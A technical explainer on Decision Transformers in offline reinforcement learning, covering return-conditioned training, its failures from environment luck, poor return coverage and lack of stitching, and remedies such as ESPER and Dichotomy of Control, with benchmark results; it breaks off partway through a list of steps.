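# Decision Transformers: how they fail after offline training, and whether retraining on their own actions corrects it

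## What is a Decision Transformer, and how does it choose its actions?

A Decision Transformer is a neural network that controls an agent, such as a robot or a game character, by predicting its next action. It bases each prediction on a record of the last few steps and on a number the user sets for how much reward the agent should still collect. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, built it on the transformer, the architecture behind large language models, and trained it on recorded behaviour much as one trains a language model on text. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions to gain reward, but it omits most of that field's usual techniques. This makes it simpler but leads to some characteristic mistakes once the model acts for itself. A natural remedy is to let it act, record what happens, and train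 it further on those records.

### States, actions, rewards and recorded data

At each step, an agent observes the *state* of its environment, such as the angles and speeds of a walking robot's joints, and takes an *action*, such as applying forces to those joints. The environment responds with a *reward*, a number that scores the step, and the next state. A *policy* is a rule that maps a state to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, and the sequence of states, actions and rewards in it is a *trajectory*. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, and the *return-to-go* at a given step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end.

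Most reinforcement learning is *online*, meaning that the agent acts, observes the result, adjusts its policy and tries again. This is slow on a real robot and dangerous in a car or a hospital. In *offline* learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories instead. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard name *behaviour policy* for whatever produced the recordings. The learner usually has no description of the behaviour policy, which may be a mixture of several policies, some of them poor.

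Conventional offline methods learn a value function, which estimates the return that will follow a state or an action, and then shift the policy towards actions with high estimates. This goes wrong when an action missing from the data receives far too high an estimate, because the policy will then favour it. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), the main rival in the early comparisons, therefore lowers the estimated value of such actions. Chen and colleagues conjectured that the Decision Transformer doesn't need this correction because it never optimises against a learned estimate.

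### Training: predict the recorded action

The Decision Transformer rewrites each trajectory as a flat sequence of tokens, three per step:

(R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …, R_T, s_T, a_T), where R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T

Here s is a state, a is an action, r is a reward and R is the return-to-go. The sequence contains returns-to-go instead of rewards because the action should depend on the reward still to come. Returns-to-go are easy to compute in training because the episode is already over.

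The network reads only the last K steps, so 3K tokens. This K is the *context length*; Chen and colleagues used 20 for simulated walking robots, 30 for most Atari games and 50 for Pong. A mask hides later tokens, so that each prediction draws only on the past and on the current return-to-go. At every state token the network outputs a guess â_t at the action that came next in the recording. For continuous actions the loss is the mean squared error,

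L = (1/K) · Σ ‖a_t − â_t‖²

and for discrete actions it is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the recorded action.

This loss does not include reward, so it weights low-return and high-return trajectories equally. Only the return-to-go placed before each state distinguishes them. For example, a three-step episode with rewards 2, 0 and 3 has returns-to-go of 5, 3 and 3, which gives the training sequence (5, s₁, a₁, 3, s₂, a₂, 3, s₃, a₃). From this sequence, the network learns to output a₁ in s₁ when 5 remains to be earned, a₂ in s₂ when 3 remains, and a₃ in s₃ when 3 remains.

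### Deployment: ask for a return, then subtract

At deployment there is no finished episode to add up, so the user supplies the first number, the *target return*. Suppose it is 5.

1. The model receives (5, s₁) and outputs an action. The environment pays 1. The control program subtracts this from the target, leaving 4.
2. The model receives (5, s₁, a₁, 4, s₂) and acts again. The environment pays 3, which leaves 1.
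3. The model receives the whole history with (1, s₃) at its end, and its last action earns 1. The episode's return is 5, as requested.

If the second step had instead given no reward, the third prompt would have contained a return-to-go of 4 with one step left, whether or not any recorded agent had ever received a reward of 4 in one step. Code outside the network subtracts each reward from the target, and nothing in the loop checks whether the remaining target is achievable.

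Choosing the target therefore takes some judgment. Chen and colleagues based it on expert performance for two of their walking robots and on about half of that for a third, whose recordings were weaker. For Atari, they used between one and five times the best return in the data. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that users generally set the target above the theoretical maximum, and that a target either too high or too low hurts performance. Within a sensible range, changing the target does change the return. In the 2021 tests, the model's returns rose and fell with the target, almost one for one on Pong and two of the walking robots, and on the game Seaquest the model could exceed the best recorded episode.

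### What the model learns with unlimited data

Suppose the recordings were endless and the network flexible enough to fit them perfectly. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what the training loss then produces, for the Decision Transformer and for every other method that predicts actions from a state and the return that followed. The answer is a conditional probability, which Bayes' rule splits into three parts:

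P(a|s,g) = β(a|s) · P(g|s,a) / P(g|s)

The first factor, β(a|s), is how often the behaviour policy took action a in state s. P(g|s,a) is how often return g followed when it did, and P(g|s) is how often g followed from that state overall. (For a Decision Transformer, s stands for the recent history as well as the current state.)

For example, the recorded agents might have gone left at a fork 80% of the time and right 20%. If a return of 5 followed 10% of the left turns and 60% of the right turns, it followed 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20% of all visits to the fork. When the user asks for a return of 5, the formula gives a probability of turning right of 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 60%, three times the share of right turns in the recordings. The model still goes left 40% of the time, although a left turn is one-sixth as likely to lead to a return of 5. A planner using the same figures to maximize the chance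 of that return would always turn right.

So the model reweights recorded behaviour. It scales each action's recorded probability in proportion to how often the requested return followed that action, and does not compare the actions to choose the best. An action that the behaviour policy never took still has zero probability, however good it might have been, while a very common action can stay likely even if the requested return rarely followed it. The version trained with squared error outputs the average of this distribution, which can be an action that no recorded agent chose.

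The abstract of the 2021 paper describes a model that "simply outputs the optimal actions". Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that this can hold exactly if the environment is deterministic, the target equals the best achievable return, and that return occurs in the data. Outside those conditions, the model can fail in several ways. In a stochastic environment, where the same action can have different outcomes, the formula favours actions that were followed by high returns, whether through luck or skill. The data may contain the requested return too rarely (poor return coverage), or contain the parts of a good trajectory but never the whole, so that the model would have to combine them (stitching). Small mistakes can carry the model into states that its training data barely contain (compounding error). The model may also treat its own action as evidence about a fact it cannot observe (auto-suggestive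 delusion), or choose an action as if the behaviour policy were going to make all the later moves (predictor-policy incoherence).

### Where the idea came from

*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) introduced the idea of giving a network reward as an input, rather than having it predict reward as other methods do. The network is trained on commands of the form "get so much reward within so much time". Any stretch of past experience can serve as a training example, because it shows how to get the reward that was obtained in that time.

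*Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned the proposal into a working algorithm and illustrated it with a four-state example small enough to solve by counting. From the first state, one action gives a reward of 2 and another gives a reward of 1. After the first action, a further move gives a reward of −1. The resulting table maps the command "2 in one step" to the first action and "1 in one step" to the second. It maps "1 in two steps" to the first action again, because 2 − 1 = 1. The method follows commands for low reward as faithfully as commands for high reward. The paper acknowledges that it does not search for an optimal policy, so any push towards high reward has to come from the choice of commands and training data.

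Kumar, Peng and Levine developed nearly the same algorithm at the same time in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019). They argued that a mediocre trajectory is a perfect training example for a policy meant to achieve a mediocre return. They also conceded that their results were still significantly worse than those of the best reinforcement learning methods of the time.

Both of these early algorithms ran online. The agent acted towards a chosen return, the program labelled the new trajectory with the return actually achieved, training resumed on the enlarged dataset, and the next target was set higher. Retraining on the model's own actions was thus part of the original design. The Decision Transformer removed it by training once on a fixed dataset, and the Online Decision Transformer restored it in 2022. Chen and colleagues added the transformer and, with it, a memory of many steps. In their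 Atari tests, cutting this memory to one step (K = 1) lowered the score on Breakout from 267.5 to 73.9 and on Pong from 106.1 to 2.5.

### The benchmark and the 2021 results

Much of the evidence about Decision Transformers comes from D4RL, a collection of datasets that Fu and colleagues published in 2020, especially the datasets for the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Each robot has to run forward as fast as it can without falling. The datasets differ in which policies controlled the robot when the data was collected.

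| Dataset | Source of the recordings |
|---|---|
| Random | An untrained policy |
| Medium | A policy whose training stopped early, at about a third of expert performance |
| Medium-replay | Everything a learning agent recorded on its way to the medium level, early failures included |
| Medium-expert | Medium and expert recordings in equal parts |
| Expert | A fully trained policy |

Raw returns differ greatly from robot to robot, so researchers report a *normalised score*, for which *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the formula:

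score = 100 × (average return − random policy's return) / (expert policy's return − random policy's return)

If a random policy earns 100 and an expert 3,100, a policy that earns 1,600 scores 50. Some good policies earn more than the expert and score above 100.

Chen and colleagues tested three medium-type datasets for each of three robots and reported an average score of 74.7 for the Decision Transformer, 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for *behaviour cloning*, which imitates the recorded actions without using returns. For Atari, they trained on 500,000 steps, 1% of the recordings of an earlier game-playing agent, and scaled the scores so that 100 matched a professional player. The Decision Transformer scored higher than CQL on Breakout (267.5 against 211.1) and slightly higher on Seaquest (2.5 against 1.7), but slightly lower on Pong (106.1 against 111.9) and far lower on Qbert (15.4 against 104.2).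 These are averages over three training runs, and the standard deviation on Breakout was 97.5. They also tested a small puzzle in which the agent must pick up a key long before it reaches a door. After training on 1,000 episodes of random actions, which succeed 3.1% of the time, the Decision Transformer succeeded in 71.8% of its attempts and CQL in 13.1%.

### How it compares in 2025 and 2026

The Decision Transformer's lead over CQL on the walking robots has not lasted. Chen and colleagues took CQL's scores from its original paper instead of running it themselves. The comparison table in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* gives CQL 80.6 across the same nine tasks and the Decision Transformer 76.2. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, list scores that average 75.0 for the Decision Transformer and 77.0 for Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), a value-based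 method that avoids estimating the value of unrecorded actions. Three newer variants of the Decision Transformer average between 82 and 84. One of them, their own, uses only the latest return-to-go, because they argue that the older ones only encode rewards already received. But hiding the older ones from an otherwise unchanged model made hardly any difference, so most of the gain seems to come from the new way of feeding in the latest return-to-go.

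Sparse rewards, which arrive rarely or only at the end of an episode, suit the method better. *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Caunhye and Jeewa, 2025) compared the methods on a simulated four-legged robot, using medium-expert data. When each trajectory was labelled only by whether it belonged to the top quarter, the Decision Transformer scored 120.6, CQL 103.4 and IQL 86.0. With a reward at every step, the order reversed, and the Decision Transformer scored 90.2, CQL 107.0 and IQL 124.2. The pattern is suggestive at best, because the comparison used one robot and four training runs per method, and CQL came out slightly ahead on the sparse medium-replay data.

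A much simpler method does about as well as the Decision Transformer when rewards are sparse. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) kept only the top 10% of trajectories and trained a small ordinary network to imitate them. On the nine D4RL tasks, with all reward moved to the final step, this filtered cloning averaged 78.2, compared with 75.4 for the Decision Transformer and 40.8 for CQL. The difference between filtered cloning and the Decision Transformer is smaller than the spread between training runs, but the Decision Transformer needed about three times the training time and twice the parameters.

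The near-tie is unsurprising given the reweighting formula. Asking for a high return gives more weight to actions from good trajectories, and filtering does the same more crudely, by giving all other trajectories zero weight. But a network conditioned on the return still learns from the trajectories that a filter would discard, which can matter a great deal when data are scarce. In the 2021 Atari tests, cloning the best 10% of the recordings scored 28.5 on Breakout, about a tenth of the Decision Transformer's score.

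## Why can asking for a high return select lucky actions instead of good ones?

The reweighting formula credits an action with every return that followed it, including lucky ones. In a deterministic environment, the return from a given state depends only on the agent's actions, but in a stochastic one it also depends on luck, which the agent can't repeat at will.

### A gamble that looks good in the records

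Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) built a one-step environment in *You Can't Count on Luck* that isolates the problem. The agent chooses one of three actions, and the agent that generated the training data chose each a third of the time.

| Action | Possible rewards | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Large gamble | 5 or −15, equally likely | −5 |
| Small gamble | 1 or −6, equally likely | −2.5 |
| Safe action | always 1 | 1 |

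The safe action is clearly the best, and a user who knows the payoffs will ask for a return of 1. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model takes the small gamble instead:

P(small gamble | return 1) = (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/3

In 600 recorded episodes, for example, the agent would take each action about 200 times. About 300 episodes would end with a reward of 1, 200 from the safe action and 100 from small gambles that succeeded. The other 100 small gambles lost 6, so they are labeled −6 and don't affect what the model does when the user asks for 1. For that request, a model that has learned these proportions perfectly takes the small gamble a third of the time and gets an average reward of −0.17.

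More data does not help, because the calculation already uses the exact probabilities. Paster and colleagues trained a return-conditioned model and their own remedy on growing amounts of data, and only the remedy improved.

A higher target return makes the results worse. Only the large gamble can return 5, so a model asked for 5 always takes it and averages −5, while an agent that picks actions at random averages −2.17. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes conditioning on a high return as favouring actions whose returns have a high upper tail, which is different from aiming for a high average.

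The 2021 experiments were unlikely to reveal this problem. Chen and colleagues tested the Decision Transformer on walking robots and Atari games, which are deterministic or nearly deterministic, so a sequence of actions that worked once will usually work again.

### How large the error can be

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a limit on how far a return-conditioned policy can fall short of its target, assuming unlimited data and a perfect fit:

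average target − average return achieved ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

H is the horizon, the number of steps in an episode. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so no return exceeds H. The quantity ε measures how far the environment is from deterministic. At every state and action, one particular reward and next state must occur with probability at least 1 − ε, though the starting state may be random. Return coverage, α, is the lowest probability, across starting states, that the behaviour policy achieves exactly the target return. The theorem also requires the user to subtract each reward from the target, as the Decision Transformer's control program does.

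A rough argument explains the main term. Over H steps, the chance that anything unusual happens is at most εH. If a fraction α of the recorded episodes reached the target, then at most a fraction εH/α of those episodes included something unusual. Imitating a lucky episode can lower the return by up to H, and multiplying the two gives εH²/α.

Suppose an episode has 10 steps, the maximum return is 10, and ε is 0.001. If a tenth of the recorded episodes reached the target, the bound is 1.2. If only one in a hundred did, the bound is 10.2, which exceeds the maximum return and so guarantees nothing. When fewer episodes reach the target, luck could explain a larger share of those that do.

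Brandfonbrener and colleagues used one-step examples to show that the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor. In one, the first action always returns 1 − ε, and the second returns 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. A model asked for a return of 1 always takes the second action, because the first never returns exactly 1. The user can fix this by asking for 1 − ε instead.

In another example, no target return makes the model reliably choose the good action. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the recordings contain 100 episodes. The good action returns 1 with probability 0.9, but the behaviour policy took it only 10 times, with 9 successes. The bad action returns 1 with probability 0.1, and the behaviour policy took it 90 times, also with 9 successes. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore chooses each action half the time and gets an average return of 0.5, although always taking the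 good action would average 0.9. The only other return in the data is 0, and a model asked for that takes the good action about 1% of the time.

Making this environment more nearly deterministic does not remove the error. With ε at 0.01, the good action almost always succeeds and the bad one almost never does. But the behaviour policy now takes the good action only 1% of the time, so each action still accounts for half of the recorded successes. The model still gets an average return of 0.5, compared with 0.99 for the best policy.

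### Imitation copies the actions but not the luck

In longer episodes, luck also affects which states the agent reaches. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) analyses success conditioning, which imitates the actions from trajectories that met a yes-or-no criterion. He warns against confusing the states on those trajectories with the states the imitating policy will visit. The successful trajectories reached their states partly through good actions and partly through lucky outcomes, and the policy can reproduce only the actions.

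Suppose a robot has to cross an icy bridge, and half of its crossings end in the river whatever it does. It completes its task 90% of the time if it reaches the far bank and 10% of the time if it falls in. The river appears in only 10% of the successful trajectories, but a robot that imitates them will still fall in during half of its episodes. In general, a state's frequency on successful trajectories equals its frequency across all trajectories times the chance of success from that state, divided by the overall chance of success.

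This matters when the model fits its training data imperfectly, because the training loss gives little weight to states that rarely lead to success. Russo bounds the resulting change in the probability of success by

√(MΔ/2)

where Δ is the amount by which the model's training loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. M, in the form that his proof uses, is the largest ratio between how often the ideal imitator visits a state and how often that state appears on successful trajectories. For the river, the ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5. If Δ is 0.002, the bound is about 7 percentage points, compared with about 3 in an environment with deterministic transitions, where M is always 1.

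### How a return threshold departs from expected reward

Success conditioning needs a yes-or-no criterion, but most tasks produce a numerical return. Russo describes a faithful way to convert returns into successes and failures. The method rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1, then labels each trajectory a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. A trajectory with a rescaled return of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being labeled a success. Any policy's success rate then equals its average rescaled return, and imitating the successes cannot lower that average.

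In practice, researchers usually call a trajectory successful if its return exceeds a threshold. This is a different objective because it ignores how far failures fall below the threshold. The table shows the policy that each criterion produces in the gambling environment, calculated from the payoffs above.

| Criterion for imitation | Large gamble | Small gamble | Safe action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
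| None (the recorded policy) | 33% | 33% | 33% | −2.17 |
| Faithful label | 26% | 32% | 42% | −1.69 |
| Return of 1 or more | 25% | 25% | 50% | −1.38 |
| Return of exactly 1 | 0% | 33% | 67% | −0.17 |
| Return of 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | −5.00 |

The faithful label is safe but changes the policy little. A threshold of 1 does better, and a threshold of 5 does great harm. Russo proves an exact formula for this trade-off. At any state, take the average one-step improvement that a substitute criterion brings and divide it by the improvement from the faithful label:

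ratio of improvements = (C′ / C) × correlation

C is the standard deviation of the success probability across actions, divided by its mean, under the faithful label. C′ is the same quantity under the substitute, and the correlation is between the two success probabilities across actions. A substitute helps if it separates the actions more sharply and still ranks them in roughly the right order. In the gambling environment with a threshold of 1, C′/C is 1.84 and the correlation is 0.91, so the improvement is about 1.7 times as large as under the faithful label. With a threshold of 5, C′/C rises to 7.4, but the correlation is −0.81 because the order of the actions is nearly reversed. The product is about −6, which means a loss six times the size of the faithful label's gain.

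Russo's own example is a choice among 100 slot machines. Ninety-nine of them pay 0.5 on average, mostly in amounts near 0 or near 1, and one reliably pays about 0.9. Moderately high thresholds select the reliable machine and do much better than the faithful label. Very high thresholds favour the volatile machines and do worse than the faithful label. The harm is tiny because a random choice already earns only 0.504 on average and no machine averages less than 0.5. The gambling environment shows the risk more clearly because a lucky action there can also lose heavily.

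A Decision Transformer conditions on an exact return rather than a threshold, but the same trade-off applies. Raising the target return can separate good actions from poor ones up to a point. Beyond that point, it mainly selects actions whose returns vary widely.

### ESPER: label each trajectory with an average return

Paster and colleagues proved that return-conditioned training reaches a goal reliably only if knowing that a trajectory reached the goal provides no extra information about how the environment behaved. A return of 1 doesn't meet this condition in the gambling environment, because it implies that the small gamble, if the agent took it, paid off. Their remedy, ESPER ("environment-stochasticity-independent representations"), trains in three phases and replaces the return with a label that meets the condition.

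1. One network assigns each trajectory to a cluster. A second network predicts the agent's actions from the state and the cluster, and a third predicts the next state from the history and the cluster. The training adjusts the clusters to help the prediction of actions but to hurt the prediction of next states. If a cluster contained only lucky outcomes, the third network could use it to predict those outcomes, so the training breaks up such clusters. Without the action predictor, putting every trajectory in a single cluster would satisfy the objective.
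2. A further network estimates the average return in each cluster. It can also do this separately for each step, using the rest of the trajectory.
3. A policy learns to predict actions from the state and this average, in place of the return that the trajectory happened to earn.

In the gambling environment, grouping by the three actions gives suitable clusters, with average returns of −5, −2.5 and 1. Every small gamble is then labeled −2.5, even if it won, so a model asked for a return of 1 always takes the safe action.

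Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on this environment and on two games. In Connect Four, the opponent has a 20% chance of being unable to play in the rightmost column. In a version of the sliding-tile game 2048, the agent wins by making a 128 tile. The best possible average return in each task is 1, and the scores are each method's best, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
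|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The gambling score for return conditioning had a standard deviation of 0.24, so it is consistent with the theoretical −0.17. The 2048 result is weaker than it looks. Gao, Wu and colleagues reused the dataset in *ACT* (2023) and counted 29,085 winning and 25,741 losing trajectories, so the recorded agents already won 53% of the time. Asking for a win raised that rate by only about four points. The recorded agents were a mixture of an expert and a random policy, and a lucky win by the random policy has the same label as a skilful win by the expert.

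ESPER's inventors designed these three fairly small tasks to expose the failure, and the method's first phase must balance the two opposing goals. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) raises two further objections. ESPER hides information about random next states but not about random rewards. It also gives the same label to two quite different behaviours if their average returns match, so a policy asked for that return may mix the two.

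Yang and colleagues also constructed a counterexample to ESPER's theorem. An agent turns left or right twice, and the clustering groups left-left with right-right. A policy that receives only its current position turns either way with equal probability both times, so half of its trajectories belong to the other cluster. The counterexample depends on a policy that has no record of its first turn, but the November 2022 version of the theorem assumes one that receives the full history. The objection therefore matters more for small networks without memory than for a Decision Transformer whose context includes the first turn.

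### Dichotomy of Control: remove the luck from the model's input

Yang and colleagues start from a similar gamble. One action has a 1% chance of a reward of 100 and otherwise gives nothing, while another always gives 10. Asking for 100 selects the first action, whose average reward is only 1. They also cite earlier counterexamples in which this kind of online training diverges in stochastic environments, so fresh data alone may not correct the error.

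Their method replaces the return with a *latent variable* z, a list of numbers in which one network summarises what happened later in the trajectory. The policy learns to predict each action from the history and z. Left unconstrained, z could record that a gamble paid off, so Yang and colleagues impose two conditions at every step:

MI(r_t ; z | history, s_t, a_t) = 0 and MI(s_{t+1} ; z | history, s_t, a_t) = 0

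MI is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Given everything up to and including the current action, z must therefore add no information about the reward or the next state. It may still contain information about the agent's later actions. In the example, z can record which action the agent took but not whether it received the 100.

Mutual information is impractical to compute directly, so Yang and colleagues train another network that uses z to tell the real reward and next state from randomly drawn ones. The more z helps, the more they penalise the summarising network.

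At deployment there is no future to summarise, so the program chooses z with the help of two extra networks. During training, one learns which values of z are plausible from the starting state, and the other learns V(z), the average return for each value. The program draws many plausible values of z and gives the policy the one with the highest V(z). In the example, V(z) is 1 for the gamble and 10 for the safe action, so the program picks the safe action.

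Yang and colleagues proved that V(z) then equals the average return the policy achieves. The proof requires that the two conditions hold exactly, that the data match the environment's true probabilities, and that the networks make no errors. Real networks make errors, and picking the highest of many estimates tends to favour overestimates, as in conventional value-based methods.

Yang and colleagues first tested Dichotomy of Control on the example in which no target return works, using 1,000 recorded choices. For comparison, they trained a policy with the Decision Transformer's objective, using a simple table instead of a transformer. That policy favored neither action, as the theory predicts, while Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible return at every setting.

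The next experiment used FrozenLake, a small grid world in which the agent may slip sideways. Each dataset contained 100 trajectories from a trained agent that took random actions part of the time. When 30% of the actions were random, the Decision Transformer and Dichotomy of Control performed about equally well. At 50%, Dichotomy of Control did better at every level of slipperiness, and at 70% the Decision Transformer did little better than plain imitation. Luck therefore seems to do the most harm when the recorded agents were poor, because fewer of their successes reflect skill.

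On simulated robots with noise added to their actions, Dichotomy of Control generally beat the Decision Transformer, most clearly on HalfCheetah and Humanoid. But Yang and colleagues list only one target return per robot for the Decision Transformer, such as 6,000 for HalfCheetah, so a better-chosen target might have narrowed the difference. A simpler latent-variable method without the two conditions also beat the Decision Transformer in most of these tests, although it was sensitive to its settings, so some of the gain may come from a richer input than a single number. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot stitch together parts of different trajectories.

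### Later remedies

More recent work also moves away from conditioning on the return that a trajectory happened to earn. Gao and colleagues condition on the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better an action is than the behaviour policy's average in the same state. In *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues likewise object that methods like Decision Transformer ignore random transitions. They guide the model with a critic, a learned estimate of value. Both approaches use value estimates, which the original Decision Transformer omitted.

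Games add another source of luck, because a high recorded return may only mean that the opponent played badly. The Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer (2024) therefore replaces the recorded return with a *minimax return*, the best return the agent can secure against the strongest opponent. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that this value is accurate only if the game is deterministic. In games with dice or random card draws, luck can still make a weak move look safe, and the 2025 paper aims to extend the approach to such games.

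## What goes wrong when the recorded data do not cover what the model needs?

Even when outcomes do not depend on luck, a return-conditioned model can fail because its training data lack the requested return, the right combination of steps, or the states the model reaches after a mistake.

### Asking for more than the data contain

The reweighting formula divides by P(g|s), the probability that return g followed state s in the recordings. If g never followed s, the formula gives 0/0 and does not define a policy. The network still outputs an action, because it accepts any number as a target return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that a target far above the recorded returns requires the network to extrapolate, and that the training objective does not constrain the result.

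Users set targets above the best recorded return because they hope for better behaviour than the recordings show. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) compares how the Decision Transformer and RvS perform as the target rises. RvS is a small ordinary network that reads only the current state and the average reward still wanted per step. On the Walker2d robot, the Decision Transformer maintained its performance when the target passed the best recorded return. RvS did so on the medium and medium-expert data, but on medium-replay, where most trajectories had low returns, its performance peaked near the best recorded return and then fell sharply.

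Their explanation is that a Decision Transformer reads the state and the return-to-go as separate tokens, so its attention layers can ignore an unfamiliar return-to-go. RvS cannot do this. To test the explanation, they combined the two tokens into one, and the modified Decision Transformer's performance fell quickly once the target return left the recorded range. If the explanation is right, the ordinary model avoids this collapse by ignoring targets outside that range, so setting a higher one does not improve its actions.

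Nguyen and colleagues then set the target to the expert's return on all nine walking-robot datasets. RvS averaged 64.6 and the Decision Transformer 66.7. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, RvS scored −0.4, no better than a random policy. The developers of RvS had reported better results, but they tuned the target for each environment. The best target for RvS was 80% of the highest recorded return on one Walker2d dataset and 100% on the other two, so no single rule works. Tuning the target by trial runs defeats the purpose of offline training.

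Their remedy makes two changes to training. The first sorts trajectories into 20 bands by return and draws from each band with a probability proportional to

f / (f + λ) × exp(−(r* − r) / κ)

Here f is the band's share of the trajectories, r is its average return and r* is the highest recorded return. The exponential gives more weight to trajectories with high returns, while the first factor stops nearly empty bands from dominating. The second change takes the top 5% of trajectories, raises their returns-to-go above the recorded maximum, and still trains the network to output the recorded actions. Given a target return above that maximum, the network then imitates good trajectories. With this remedy, RvS rose to 76.5 and the Decision Transformer to 71.9, and the Decision Transformer gained most on medium-replay data.

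Modest extrapolation sometimes works, as it did on Seaquest in the 2021 tests. *Offline Adaptation of Quadruped Locomotion using Diffusion Models* (2024) reports a similar result for a four-legged robot controlled by a diffusion model, which produces actions by gradually removing noise. The training returns ranged from 0.07 to 0.68, but with a requested return of 1, the model earned more reward than it did without a target, and nearly as much as a model whose training returns covered the whole range from 0 to 1. However, this controller is not a Decision Transformer, and the requested return was only about 47% above the highest training return.

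### When the right return is exponentially rare

The recorded data can contain too few examples of a return even when the environment allows it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a deterministic example in which the agent first chooses between two rooms, and the recorded agents chose each room half the time. In the good room, one action gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent repeat it, but the recorded agents took it only 10% of the time. In the poor room, the corresponding action gives a reward of 0.5, and they took it half the time. The other action in each room ends the rewards.

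Suppose the user asks for a return of 3. In the good room this takes three rewarded actions in a row, which has a 1-in-1,000 chance under the recorded agents' behavior. In the poor room it takes six, but the recorded agents chose the rewarded action more often there, so the chance is 1 in 64. The model therefore mostly chooses the poor room. Requesting a higher return makes it favor the poor room even more, until the request exceeds H/2, the highest return possible there in an episode of H steps. Only the good room can produce such a return, but the recorded agents would have to take an action they chose 10% of the time more than H/2 times in a row. The dataset therefore needs about 10^(H/2) episodes to contain a single example, or ten billion if each episode has 20 steps.

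Value-based methods need far less data here because they use *dynamic programming*, which estimates the value of a state from the reward for one step plus the estimated value of the next state. The data must contain each useful step, but not a long run of them. About one episode in 20 contains the rewarded action in the good room.

The problem also arises with neural networks. Brandfonbrener and colleagues recorded 100 random walks by a point on a plane with a goal region at its centre, then added a penalty for being in a ring around the goal. Walks that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so positive returns were very rare, and neither the Decision Transformer nor RvS learned to achieve one. When the reward rose gradually as the point approached the goal, both performed well, although IQL still did better.

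### Good parts without a good whole

For example, a small maze might have an entrance, a junction and an exit worth a reward of 1. One group of recorded agents starts at the entrance. Half of them walk to the junction and turn into a dead end, and the rest go elsewhere and earn nothing. A second group starts at a side door, passes through the junction and takes the exit. The recordings contain both halves of the route from entrance to exit, but no agent walked the whole route.

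This is essentially a three-state example by Brandfonbrener and colleagues. A model given a target return of 1 at the entrance has no recorded behaviour to reweight, because every trajectory from there returned 0. If the user sets the target to 0 instead, the model heads for the junction half the time and then takes the dead end. Memory makes this worse, because even if the user raised the target to 1 at the junction, every recorded agent with that history turned the wrong way. Dynamic programming avoids the problem. Someone reached the exit from the junction, so it assigns a value of 1 to the junction and to the step that leads there.

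In a matching experiment with a simulated point and a wall, the Decision Transformer failed completely, while RvS, which has no memory, did almost as well as the value-based methods. RvS followed the most common recorded action until it reached states from which the data led to the goal, which is not really stitching. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues added recordings that set off in another direction, RvS failed too.

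Chen and colleagues reported more hopeful evidence in 2021. They trained a model on random walks through a graph, and it found shortest paths that no expert had demonstrated. But their procedure generated the largest possible return again at every node, whereas the ordinary Decision Transformer subtracts rewards from a target return set at the start.

Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2023), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, removed the best trajectories from the Hopper medium-replay dataset, a larger share each time, and retrained each method on what remained. CQL generally did better than the best remaining trajectory, but the Decision Transformer never did.

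### Why more data do not supply the missing combinations

In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) explain stitching as a problem of generalisation. They analyse models that receive a goal state instead of a return. Each training example pairs a state with a goal that the same trajectory reached later. In their five-state example, some trajectories go from state 2 to state 3 and others from 3 to 4, but none goes from 2 to 4, so the model never trains on state 2 with goal 4.

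Ghugare and colleagues compare the recorded agents with a blended policy, which chooses each action in a given state as often as all the agents together did. The blended policy visits every state as often as the recorded agents did, but it can go from state 2 to state 4, which none of them does. They define *combinatorial generalisation* as performing as well on the blended policy's state-goal pairs as on the training pairs. More recordings from the same agents add more of the same pairs, so even an infinite dataset would not supply the missing ones. Ordinary guarantees for supervised learning do not apply, because they require test and training examples to come from the same distribution.

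The standard maze datasets in D4RL are a weak test of this ability, because most of their test pairs of start and goal already appear together in some trajectory. Ghugare and colleagues therefore recorded new datasets in which each agent kept to its own region of the maze, then tested the Decision Transformer and RvS on routes between regions. Both did poorly. In the mazes where the agent is a simple point, ten times as much data (10 million steps) hardly improved the Decision Transformer, and adding layers had no effect.

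Their remedy creates the missing pairs before training:

1. Take a recorded state and action, together with a goal that the trajectory reached later.
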